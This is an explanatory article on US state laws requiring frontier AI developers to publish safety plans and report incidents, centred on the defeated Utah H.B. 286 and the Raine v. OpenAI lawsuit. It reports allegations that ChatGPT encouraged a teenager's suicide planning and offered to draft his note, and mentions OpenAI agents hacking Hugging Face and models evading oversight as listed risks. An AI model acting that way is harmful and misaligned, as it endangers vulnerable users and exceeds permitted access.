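# Laws requiring AI companies to disclose safety plans and harmful incidents

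## Background: safety plans, incident reports and the harms that prompted them

AI safety disclosure laws require companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish plans for managing severe risks and to report certain incidents to the government. California enacted the first in the United States in September 2025. New York followed that December and Illinois in July 2026, while a Utah bill, H.B. 286, failed earlier in 2026. Congress has passed no equivalent. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by three attorneys at the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the state laws already amount to a de facto national standard because their definitions and core duties nearly match and the same few developers operate in all three states.

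Nearly everything in these laws concerns information. None of the three lets a state official block a model's release because it looks dangerous.

### Frontier models and the 10^26 threshold

The laws apply to developers of "frontier models". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both define a frontier model as a foundation model whose training takes more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. ChatGPT runs on foundation models.

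The threshold is a hundred trillion trillion operations. A chip doing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would take nearly four months. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

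A company that crosses the threshold is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents, as each law defines them. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety plan.

The laws use computation as a proxy for danger, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. It is also expensive enough that the threshold excludes nearly every start-up and university. The figure of 10^26 operations predates the state laws. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, used it to decide which companies had to report to the federal government.

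Training compute is still a crude measure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", mention the number of users as another possible measure, and advise lawmakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as adjust the threshold. A model can be among the most capable of its day and still fall outside the legal definition. They use "frontier model" to mean the most capable foundation models, and their list for March 2025 includes Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which is so small that its training almost certainly used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

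### What the developer knows and outsiders do not

Anyone can question a released chatbot, but only the developer sees what went into its training, how it did on safety tests before release, how often its safeguards fail across millions of conversations, and what the company's unreleased models can do. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity" in the industry and say it is worst in how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and the effects of their models once people use them.

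Internal use is the hardest to observe because a model that a company runs only on its own premises has no outside users who might notice something odd. To address this, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

### Three kinds of disclosure

People use "disclosure" in this debate for three different documents, and it matters a good deal which one a law demands.

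A company writes a safety plan before any harm occurs and posts it on its website whether or not anything has ever gone wrong. For example, a company about to release a model that knows a lot of biology would explain how it tests whether a model could give expert-level help with a biological weapon, what result would count as a warning, and what it would do then. The statutes call this document a "frontier AI framework".

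Developers send incident reports to an authority after an event. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves) and somebody is injured as a result. Under the New York law, the developer has 72 hours to send the state a report. On the state's form, the developer gives the date, a short plain description of the event and the reasons it qualifies. The report is exempt from New York's public-records law, so a newspaper could not get it through a records request.

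In a post-incident plan, a company explains what went wrong and what it will change. OpenAI published something close to one on 26 August 2025, the day a family sued it over their son's death, although no law required it to. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), it was a blog post about safeguards the company hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

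The laws in California, New York and Illinois require the safety plan and the incident report, but none of them requires a post-incident plan. The closest they come is requiring a large frontier developer to publish a materially changed safety plan, with a justification, within 30 days. The 30 days start with the company's decision to change the plan rather than with the incident, so a developer could report an incident on time, leave its plan unchanged, and be in full compliance.

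Two other provisions narrow the gap a little. In New York and Illinois, the plan must describe how the company responds to critical safety incidents and any criteria that trigger updates, and the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own plan. So a company that promises in its plan to revise it after every serious incident must do so, though nothing requires it to make that promise.

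### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI's blog post coincided with what is probably the best-known chatbot lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability (where the family need not prove carelessness) and negligence. The other three are unfair competition, wrongful death, and a survival action, which lets the family pursue claims Adam himself would have had.

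The Raines allege that ChatGPT validated their son Adam's suicidal thoughts, then encouraged and helped him to plan his death, as their lawyers say in the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI had warning. The fullest summary of that claim is *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* by Orlins, who openly sides with the family. It says that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, and that the conversations continued. If this is right, it is a good example of a developer having safety information while the parents knew nothing.

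OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that, in its November 2025 response, the company attributed the harm to Adam's misuse of the product, pointed to terms of service that prohibit users from seeking advice about self-harm, and argued that his parents had quoted his chats selectively. It also claimed that he had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts since age 11, years before he used it. According to Orlins, OpenAI also said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The logs OpenAI cites are under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's account against the full conversations.

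No court has decided who is right. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy put the suit into a coordinated proceeding with eleven others. His order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), records that OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. It also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that plaintiffs' lawyers told a San Francisco judge to expect 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation could last years. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate suits against OpenAI that share lawyers and long identical passages.

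Litigation can force a company to hand over records that it would never publish. But these records come late, cover one set of facts at a time, and are often sealed.

The new disclosure laws mostly do not cover a death like this one. "Catastrophic risk" in the New York and Illinois texts means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of a listed type, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading human control. Critical safety incidents include some smaller events, among them a loss of control that injures one person, but a chatbot's conversations with a teenager would be hard to fit into that category, however badly the chatbot behaved. Utah's H.B. 286 would have added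 separate duties concerning chatbots and children. Some break-ins by AI agents are also not covered. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, California said the event did not meet its reporting threshold.

### From voluntary plans to state law

The laws began with forecasts of disaster, before most of the harms that people now cite in their favor had occurred, which helps explain this mismatch.

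Companies wrote safety plans before any state asked for them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published a Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each tied tests for dangerous capabilities to precautions the company said it would take. The New York State Senate's bill states that the major developers have made such plans an industry practice, but that not all developers provide the "consistent and sufficient" information needed to protect the public. A more obvious weakness is that a company can rewrite a voluntary plan whenever it becomes inconvenient, without having to explain why.

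In 2024 California's legislature tried something much stronger. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, aimed to prevent the catastrophic harms that many experts had warned of, in the words of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It went well past disclosure. A developer would have needed the means to shut a model down completely, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Among his objections was that the bill picked out models by size and cost without asking whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. (The law he signed a year later has a computing threshold all the same.)

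That September Newsom also asked three researchers, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead work on what the state should do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. It argues that evidence for policy should include modeling, simulation and the history of other industries as well as harms already observed, which in effect supports requiring a safety plan before any harm has occurred. It also recommends a system for reporting adverse events, because even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent every bad outcome.

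Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, turned much of this advice into law. *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. That seems fair, because SB 53 kept the duty to publish and report but dropped the power to keep a dangerous model off the market. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law also protects whistleblowers, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

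New York's RAISE Act ended up similar to California's law, but the legislature first passed a tougher version in mid-2025. After pressure from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on terms much closer to California's, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The legislature then passed the replacement text, which Hochul signed in March 2026.

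Representative Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, said the harms were no longer theoretical and cited what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting and an attack on a municipal water utility, as quoted in WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Anthropic backed the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected to the yearly audit by an independent third party, the one big addition Illinois made to the template.

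| Measure | Status | Safety plan required from | Incident reports required from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | – | – |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; replacement text signed 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Utah H.B. 286 | Failed in 2026 | – | – |
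| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2027 |

As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the text that the Illinois General Assembly passed sets a later date only for the safety plan and the audits. Throughout 2027, Illinois will require incident reports from companies that do not yet need a safety plan under its law, although the large ones should already have published one for California.

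## The Utah AI Transparency Act: its text and its defeat

Utah's H.B. 286 was close to California's law, with one large addition, a set of duties concerning chatbots and children. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced the bill in January 2026. A week later, a House committee replaced his text with a "first substitute", which remained the current version until the bill died. That substitute, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have taken effect on 6 May 2026.

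### Who would have had to do what

The bill uses the familiar thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large frontier developer. It exempts universities to the extent that they build or use frontier models only for academic research.

Almost every duty would have fallen on large developers, including the duty to report incidents. A smaller frontier developer's only significant obligations would have been not to mislead people about its risks and not to punish whistleblowers.

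A large frontier developer would have had to publish a public safety plan on its website, describing in detail how it:

1. builds national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the plan;
2. sets thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses models against them;
3. applies precautions based on those assessments;
4. reviews the assessments and precautions when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
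5. uses third parties to assess the risks and how well the precautions work;
6. revisits and updates the plan, including any criteria that trigger an update, and decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures;
7. protects the weights of unreleased models from tampering and theft;
8. identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
9. uses internal governance to make sure all of this happens;
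10. manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

These items list the topics the plan must cover, but the company decides what to say about each. A developer could set the thresholds in item 2 very high, and the state would have no ground under the bill to object. But the developer would also have to "implement" and "comply with" whatever it writes, so violating its own plan would be illegal.

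Item 5 requires a company to describe how it uses outside assessors, but no provision requires it to hire any. A company that does all its testing in-house could argue that one sentence saying so is enough.

If the company makes a material change to the plan, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The bill does not define "material". As in the enacted laws, an incident does not start the 30-day period.

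### The child protection plan and the release summaries

A large frontier developer needs a second plan if it operates a "covered chatbot", a service that holds humanlike conversations, has at least one million monthly active users, and is foreseeably likely to attract minors. The chatbot can run on any foundation model, including one well below the computing threshold. Because the operator must be a large frontier developer, the bill would not have covered a start-up's companion app, even one with millions of teenage users.

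The child protection plan has seven required elements. Six match items in the public safety plan (standards, precautions, third parties, updates, incident response and governance), and the seventh is an assessment of child safety risks. The child protection plan omits the public safety plan's items on risk thresholds, the security of model weights, internal use and review before release. The omission of review before release is surprising, because Fiefia's main example was a model that he thought OpenAI had released too early.

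A separate section partly makes up for this. Before putting a new or substantially modified model into a covered chatbot, the company must publish a summary of its child safety assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to fulfill the plan. A parallel rule requires companies to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model. Neither rule sets a waiting period, so a company could post the summary an hour before release.

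Companies may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

### Reports, penalties and a gap in the drafting

The bill would have required large developers to report critical safety incidents and child safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering them. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers would also have had to tell law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours. They would also have had to send the office the same kind of quarterly summary of risks from internal use of their models that New York and Illinois require.

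The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers would have had to give employees an anonymous channel for raising safety concerns and send monthly updates to anyone who raised one. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement and double back pay.

The bill forbids every frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or risks to children, but the penalties apply only to "a large frontier developer that violates this part". A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could have lied about its model's dangers and paid nothing under this act, though other laws, such as those on consumer fraud, might still have applied. The whistleblower provisions, by contrast, let employees sue any frontier developer.

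This looks like a drafting mistake. The redaction clause contains a similar one, where a redaction by a "frontier developer" creates duties for "the large frontier developer". A short amendment could have fixed both.

### What the bill would have done in the Raine case

Fiefia presented the bill to the committee with the story of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI over his suicide. The act would have covered OpenAI if it had been in force from 2024 and the company had met both thresholds.

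Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to publish a child protection plan covering the risk of self-harm, and then a summary of its child safety tests before it put the model Adam used into ChatGPT. In *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*, Cabrera (2026) reports that Fiefia told the committee OpenAI had rushed out this model to keep up with a competitor. The bill sets no minimum amount of testing, so the company could have kept its release date and published a summary of a short test. Journalists and researchers might have noticed that the test was short, and a summary that hid this could have counted as misleading. It seems unlikely that Adam's parents would have looked for such a document.

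It is harder to say whether OpenAI would have had to report to the state afterwards. The bill defines a child safety incident as one in which a covered chatbot, interacting with a minor, behaves in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), the lawsuit quotes a chat log in which Adam said he did not want his parents to blame themselves. ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them survival, then offered to help write a note. An adult who wrote that to a suicidal teenager would have trouble denying recklessness.

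OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and the bill's wording would have helped the company. The bill's definition of a child safety *risk* covers death or injury "as a result of self-harm", but its definition of a child safety *incident* omits those words. A lawyer could argue that the difference was deliberate, and that companies had to plan for self-harm but not report it. Fiefia is very unlikely to have intended this, given the story he told.

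The bill also does not define when a company "discovers" an incident. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If automated flags count as discovery, a report might have been due while he was still alive, although the flags were on his messages and the incident would be the chatbot's behavior. If an employee has to know, the reporting period might not have started until 26 August 2025, when his parents sued. The deadline would then have been 10 September, about five months after his death.

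The public would probably not have seen the report. The office could have classified it as a protected record and passed it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Apart from that, its contents would have appeared only in anonymized, aggregated form in the office's annual report.

Nobody would have had to interrupt the conversations or alert Adam's parents, unless OpenAI's own plan promised it. The 24-hour notice would not have applied either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. After the death, OpenAI would not have had to publish an account of what went wrong or change its plan.

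Adam lived in California, but that might not have excluded his case from the bill's reporting duty. Although Cabrera describes the duty as covering Utah children, the bill defines a minor simply as a person under 18. Read literally, it would have required companies to report incidents involving children anywhere.

### The arguments over the bill

Fiefia argued that he was asking for very little. He promised "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms", and said he had already removed a mandatory third-party audit and the creation of safety protocol standards. He said companies had already committed to safety protocols, and the state was only asking them to post them publicly. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who sat beside him at the hearing, said that making money was the only principle now guiding AI, because almost no laws governed it. Cabrera reports that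 most people who spoke during public comment supported the bill.

TechNet, the industry group that later objected to Illinois's audits, sent Andrew Wood to oppose the bill. Wood said it went well beyond California's and New York's laws by adding requirements and accelerating timelines. His complaint about timelines is hard to reconcile with the bill's 15-day reporting deadline, which is far longer than New York's 72 hours. Model Republic points out in *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, an advocacy piece, that California's deadline is also 15 days. The complaint fits the bill's starting date better, since New York's law does not take effect until 2027.

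Wood's other objection was stronger. He said the bill mixed up child safety, which depends on a whole product, with highly technical requirements for frontier models, and that this combination made several provisions unworkable and would discourage AI development in Utah. He has a point, since how a chatbot treats a distressed teenager has little to do with whether its maker has ever used 10^26 operations in training. Because the bill tied the two together, it would not have covered smaller companion apps. But this is an argument for covering more companies, which Wood was not asking for.

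Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore, the legislature's main authority on AI, worried that the bill would influence how companies build future models. He told the Deseret News (2026) that Utah had always wanted "a super light touch" on development and that the bill needed work, though he did not call it dead. Fiefia replied that the bill did not touch development at all. That is a little overstated, because a company with no risk thresholds and no review before release would have had to create both and follow them. The change would have been small for the big laboratories, which mostly had such plans already.

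Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, told the same paper that AI companies already respond quickly to market forces. He thought Fiefia's bills blamed AI for much deeper mental health problems, could raise First Amendment concerns, and rested on "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users. A handful of lawsuits cannot show how common these harms are, but incident reports would have been one way to find out, and the companies hold most of the evidence. Fiefia's supporters could cite a January poll in which more than 90 percent of Utah voters backed every part of H.B. 286. Two advocacy groups, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll, and it measured popularity rather than whether the bill would have worked.

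Some critics on the right were more worried about privacy. Conservative Ladies of America's *Why the White House Wants Utah's AI Transparency Bill Dead* argues that companies cannot protect minors without knowing who is a minor, which would push them toward age checks and persistent tracking. The bill requires neither, but a company that promised special treatment for children in its plan would have faced that pressure. The reporting rule might have discouraged both, since a company that does not know its users' ages will discover fewer incidents involving minors. The group also complains that terms such as "child safety risk" and "critical safety incident" are loosely defined. The bill defines both at length, but much in the definitions is open to dispute.

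House Speaker Mike Schultz raised national security and said he could understand the Trump administration's concerns about states writing such matters into law, according to Utah News Dispatch's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told KUER that the White House had expressed national security concerns too, but did not explain them when asked. The bill already let companies redact information on national security grounds, and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful federal activity. Without a specific objection, it is difficult to know what more an amendment could have done.

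The bill also had conservative defenders. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that child safety and consumer protection are traditional state powers. He added that if American governments do nothing, companies operating worldwide may adopt the strictest foreign rules, so Americans would live under standards written in Europe or China.

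### What it would have cost

The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the Department of Commerce $54,800 once and $105,000 a year, plus $122,700 a year for litigation by the attorney general. It also projects $1 million a year in penalties, which would leave the state with a net gain of $772,300 a year.

The surplus comes entirely from an assumption that one company a year would commit a first violation and pay the maximum penalty. The litigation money would have come from a new account funded by penalties, other recoveries, interest and any money the legislature added. The bill appropriated nothing, so the attorney general might have had to win a case or go back to lawmakers before the account held anything to spend. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026), on the original text, estimated a yearly cost to Commerce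 of $208,000 and included no revenue from penalties.

Even the higher figure is tiny for an office that would have had to read safety plans and incident reports from some of the world's richest companies.

### How the bill died

The bill had early support in committee, where members voted 8–0 in favor with two absent, according to the committee's report to the Speaker (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). The *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (Utah Legislature, 2026) list Fiefia as a member of the committee.

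The full House never voted on the bill. On 5 February it came up for its third reading, when the House debates and votes. Fiefia told Adam's story again, and then Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. Circling a bill sets it aside on the calendar without a vote, and members can bring it back at any time.

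A week later, the White House issued a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), saying the administration was "categorically opposed" to the legislation and calling it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo contains no legal argument or proposed changes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | The committee recommends the substitute, 8–0 with two absent |
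| About 1 February | White House officials start urging Fiefia to drop the bill, by Axios's account |
| 5 February | The House circles the bill |
| 12 February | The White House issues its memo |
| 3 March | The House sends the bill back to its Rules Committee |
| 6 March | The House strikes the enacting clause and files the bill |

The House dates come from PRIA's bill tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) gives the same dates up to the circling. The House strikes the enacting clause, the words that would make a bill law, to dispose of bills it has not passed.

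The memo came seven days after the bill was circled, so it cannot have caused the bill to stall on 5 February. UPR wrongly puts the memo "just days" before the circling.

Private pressure from the White House might have led to the bill being circled, or set aside. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 15 February, cites a source who said White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks and told him nothing he could do would satisfy them. That would put the first conversations around 1 February, a few days before the circling. In NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), Fiefia also said the memo was no "huge shocker" because he had already been hearing the administration's concerns. But there is no public evidence that Snider acted on the White House's wishes. Legislators set bills aside for many reasons, and a newspaper had reported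 Cullimore's doubts before the committee met.

The memo probably kept the bill from coming back. The House had a month after the circling to revive it, but Schultz said lawmakers would keep studying it instead. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had caused "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it", as quoted in Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). McKay wanted the bill to pass, but her account fits the dates better than the simpler story that the White House stopped it with a letter.

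The intervention angered other Republicans. Axios reports that 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump in early March to object to officials pressuring legislators in Utah and elsewhere. ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group that includes parents who have lost children, complained that the White House had offered no specific objection that anyone could answer. A White House official later told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not enact child safety protections. The official did not address the memo, which made no exception for the child protection plan.

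### The chatbot bill that did reach the Senate

H.B. 286 never reached the state Senate, though several outlets report that it died there, including Broadband Breakfast in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) and PYMNTS in *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). The tracker run by Better Utah, an advocacy group, shows every Senate stage blank and the bill's last stop as the "House file for bills not passed". The confusion may come from the memo, which went to the Senate majority leader, or from a different Fiefia bill that did fail in the Senate.

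H.B. 438, on companion chatbots, took almost the opposite approach, regulating how a chatbot behaves as well as what its maker publishes. As introduced in the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the bill had no computing or revenue threshold and applied to chatbots capable of emotionally intimate engagement, such as by playing the role of a friend. Suppliers would have needed systems to spot signs of suicidal thinking or mental decline across a whole conversation, rather than message by message, and to avoid making things worse. They would also have had to disclose, at least every three months, how well these systems worked and how many dangerous situations Utah users had reported.

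Legislators rewrote the bill several times. The version that passed the House required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human. Utah News Dispatch reports that it also banned chatbots from giving minors content that promoted suicide or self-harm, and required crisis resources for users who expressed suicidal thoughts. In a case like Adam's, these duties would have mattered more than anything in H.B. 286 because they would have applied during the conversations. ChatGPT would probably have fallen under the definition in the bill as introduced, which depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company markets it.

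H.B. 438 had much broader support. Cullimore co-sponsored it, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with it. The House passed it 68–1 on 20 February, but the Senate rejected it 12–15 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). It fell three votes short of passing, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. The White House memo had not mentioned this bill.

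### Since the defeat

A week after the memo, Governor Spencer Cox, also a Republican, said that regulation should be left to the states and that he would get involved once companies started selling "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", KUER reports.

In an open letter on 14 September 2026, Cox also called on Congress to require reports of serious safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, provide for independent evaluation of the most advanced models, and block sales of AI chips to China. The first two requests overlap with H.B. 286. The third goes further than the bill, because Fiefia had removed the audit from it. Cox wanted the federal rules to be a "national floor — not a ceiling" that would not preempt the states, according to Fox 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework*. Rascon reports in *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* that Cox had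 cited the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face in a television interview the day before the letter.

Fiefia publicly called the memo the start of a "future partnership and dialogue". He then ran for the state Senate with AI regulation at the center of his campaign, as AP's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) describes. On 23 June he beat the sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, and by late November he was senator-elect.

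He will therefore sit in the chamber that rejected his chatbot bill. Broadband Breakfast reports that it was still unclear on 29 November whether he would introduce another frontier AI bill there in 2027. Utah lawmakers have other AI plans for that session, including limits on the use of AI in election campaigns (Rikard-Bell, 2026, *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out*).

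## What a safety plan must say and how far it binds the company

California, New York and Illinois let each company decide how safe its models should be. They require large frontier developers to publish a safety plan covering a list of topics, and make it illegal to depart from that plan. All three laws use the same wording, requiring the company to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the plan. A promise that a company could drop at will in 2024 becomes a legal duty once the company puts it in the plan.

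### Ten topics and no required answers

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that a safety plan must cover, from the use of national and international standards to the risks of internal use. New York and Illinois repeat the list almost word for word.

No topic has a minimum standard, so a plan that describes poor security covers that topic as well as one that describes good security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

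When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, the laws also require it to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to fulfill its plan. Most companies put this in a system card, the document that describes how they tested a model. Smaller frontier developers must publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Anyone can then compare a release with the company's plan, which is how the first public dispute under SB 53 began.

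Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended New York law closely tracks California's. But California and Illinois require a developer to say how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York official could therefore argue more easily than a California official that a one-sentence answer breaks the law.

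New York also lets the office that runs its law add reporting and publication duties by regulation. Examples in the statute include requiring companies to provide information after an incident and to send their plans to the office. This power concerns what companies disclose, so using it to set safety standards would be hard to justify.

Illinois does more to check compliance. Starting in 2028, an outside auditor must examine each year whether a large developer has met the law's requirements for safety plans and disclosures. The Illinois General Assembly's text also requires the release summaries to be machine-readable, which would make it easier to compare many at once.

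### Why a vague plan is safer for the company

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, have each written a safety plan. Alder's plan says that before each release it will give the model 100 laboratory problems that the maker of a biological weapon would have to solve. If the model solves more than 60, Alder will not release it until outside specialists have spent 500 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Birch's plan says that the company assesses biological risk before release by appropriate methods and applies safeguards in proportion to the risk.

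Each company then trains a model that solves 64 of the problems. Alder's specialists have spent 450 hours trying to get past its safeguards without success, and Alder releases the model because it is in a hurry. Birch hires no specialists, decides that its existing safeguards are proportionate, and releases its model the same day. Only Alder has broken the law, although it took far more care than Birch. Its lawyers would probably advise it to remove the numbers from the next version of its safety plan.

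Birch still runs some risk. Its release summary must include the results of its assessments and the extent of outside involvement, so readers could see that no outsider had tested the safeguards. In New York, its plan might also be too thin to count as detailed. Both problems are less serious than clearly breaking a numerical commitment that the company chose itself.

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 just before the law took effect, and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Gallagher describes the legal plan as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding precautions attached to them. This is a critic's description, since Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue.

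OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 for California's law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

An innocent reason for having two documents is that the state laws cover smaller harms than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does. The framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the state laws start at more than 50 people or $1 billion. Relying on the Preparedness Framework alone might have left out risks that the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the statutory language about foreseeable and material risks much more closely.

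Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legally required safety plan may also protect a company less than it seems. New York and Illinois define a safety plan as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, and a prosecutor could argue that a voluntary policy fits that description, whatever the company calls it. No court has ruled on this.

### The case for leaving the content open

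Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, says SB 53's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. OpenAI's testing supports his argument. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company used to report results on high school, college and professional hacking challenges, but now reports only the professional ones because its models have improved so much. A statute that named the easier tests in 2024 would have been out of date within two years.

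The common list of topics also makes it easier for researchers to compare plans, for example on how companies secure their model weights. A company with nothing to say on a topic will look bad next to its competitors, but this matters only if someone reads the plans and customers, investors or officials care how they compare.

Even if a company's plan is vague, all three laws forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The laws also forbid large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their plans. The ban on misleading statements about risk applies wherever the company makes them, including in a voluntary policy or a blog post. It does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, an exception that California's legislators added to meet industry objections.

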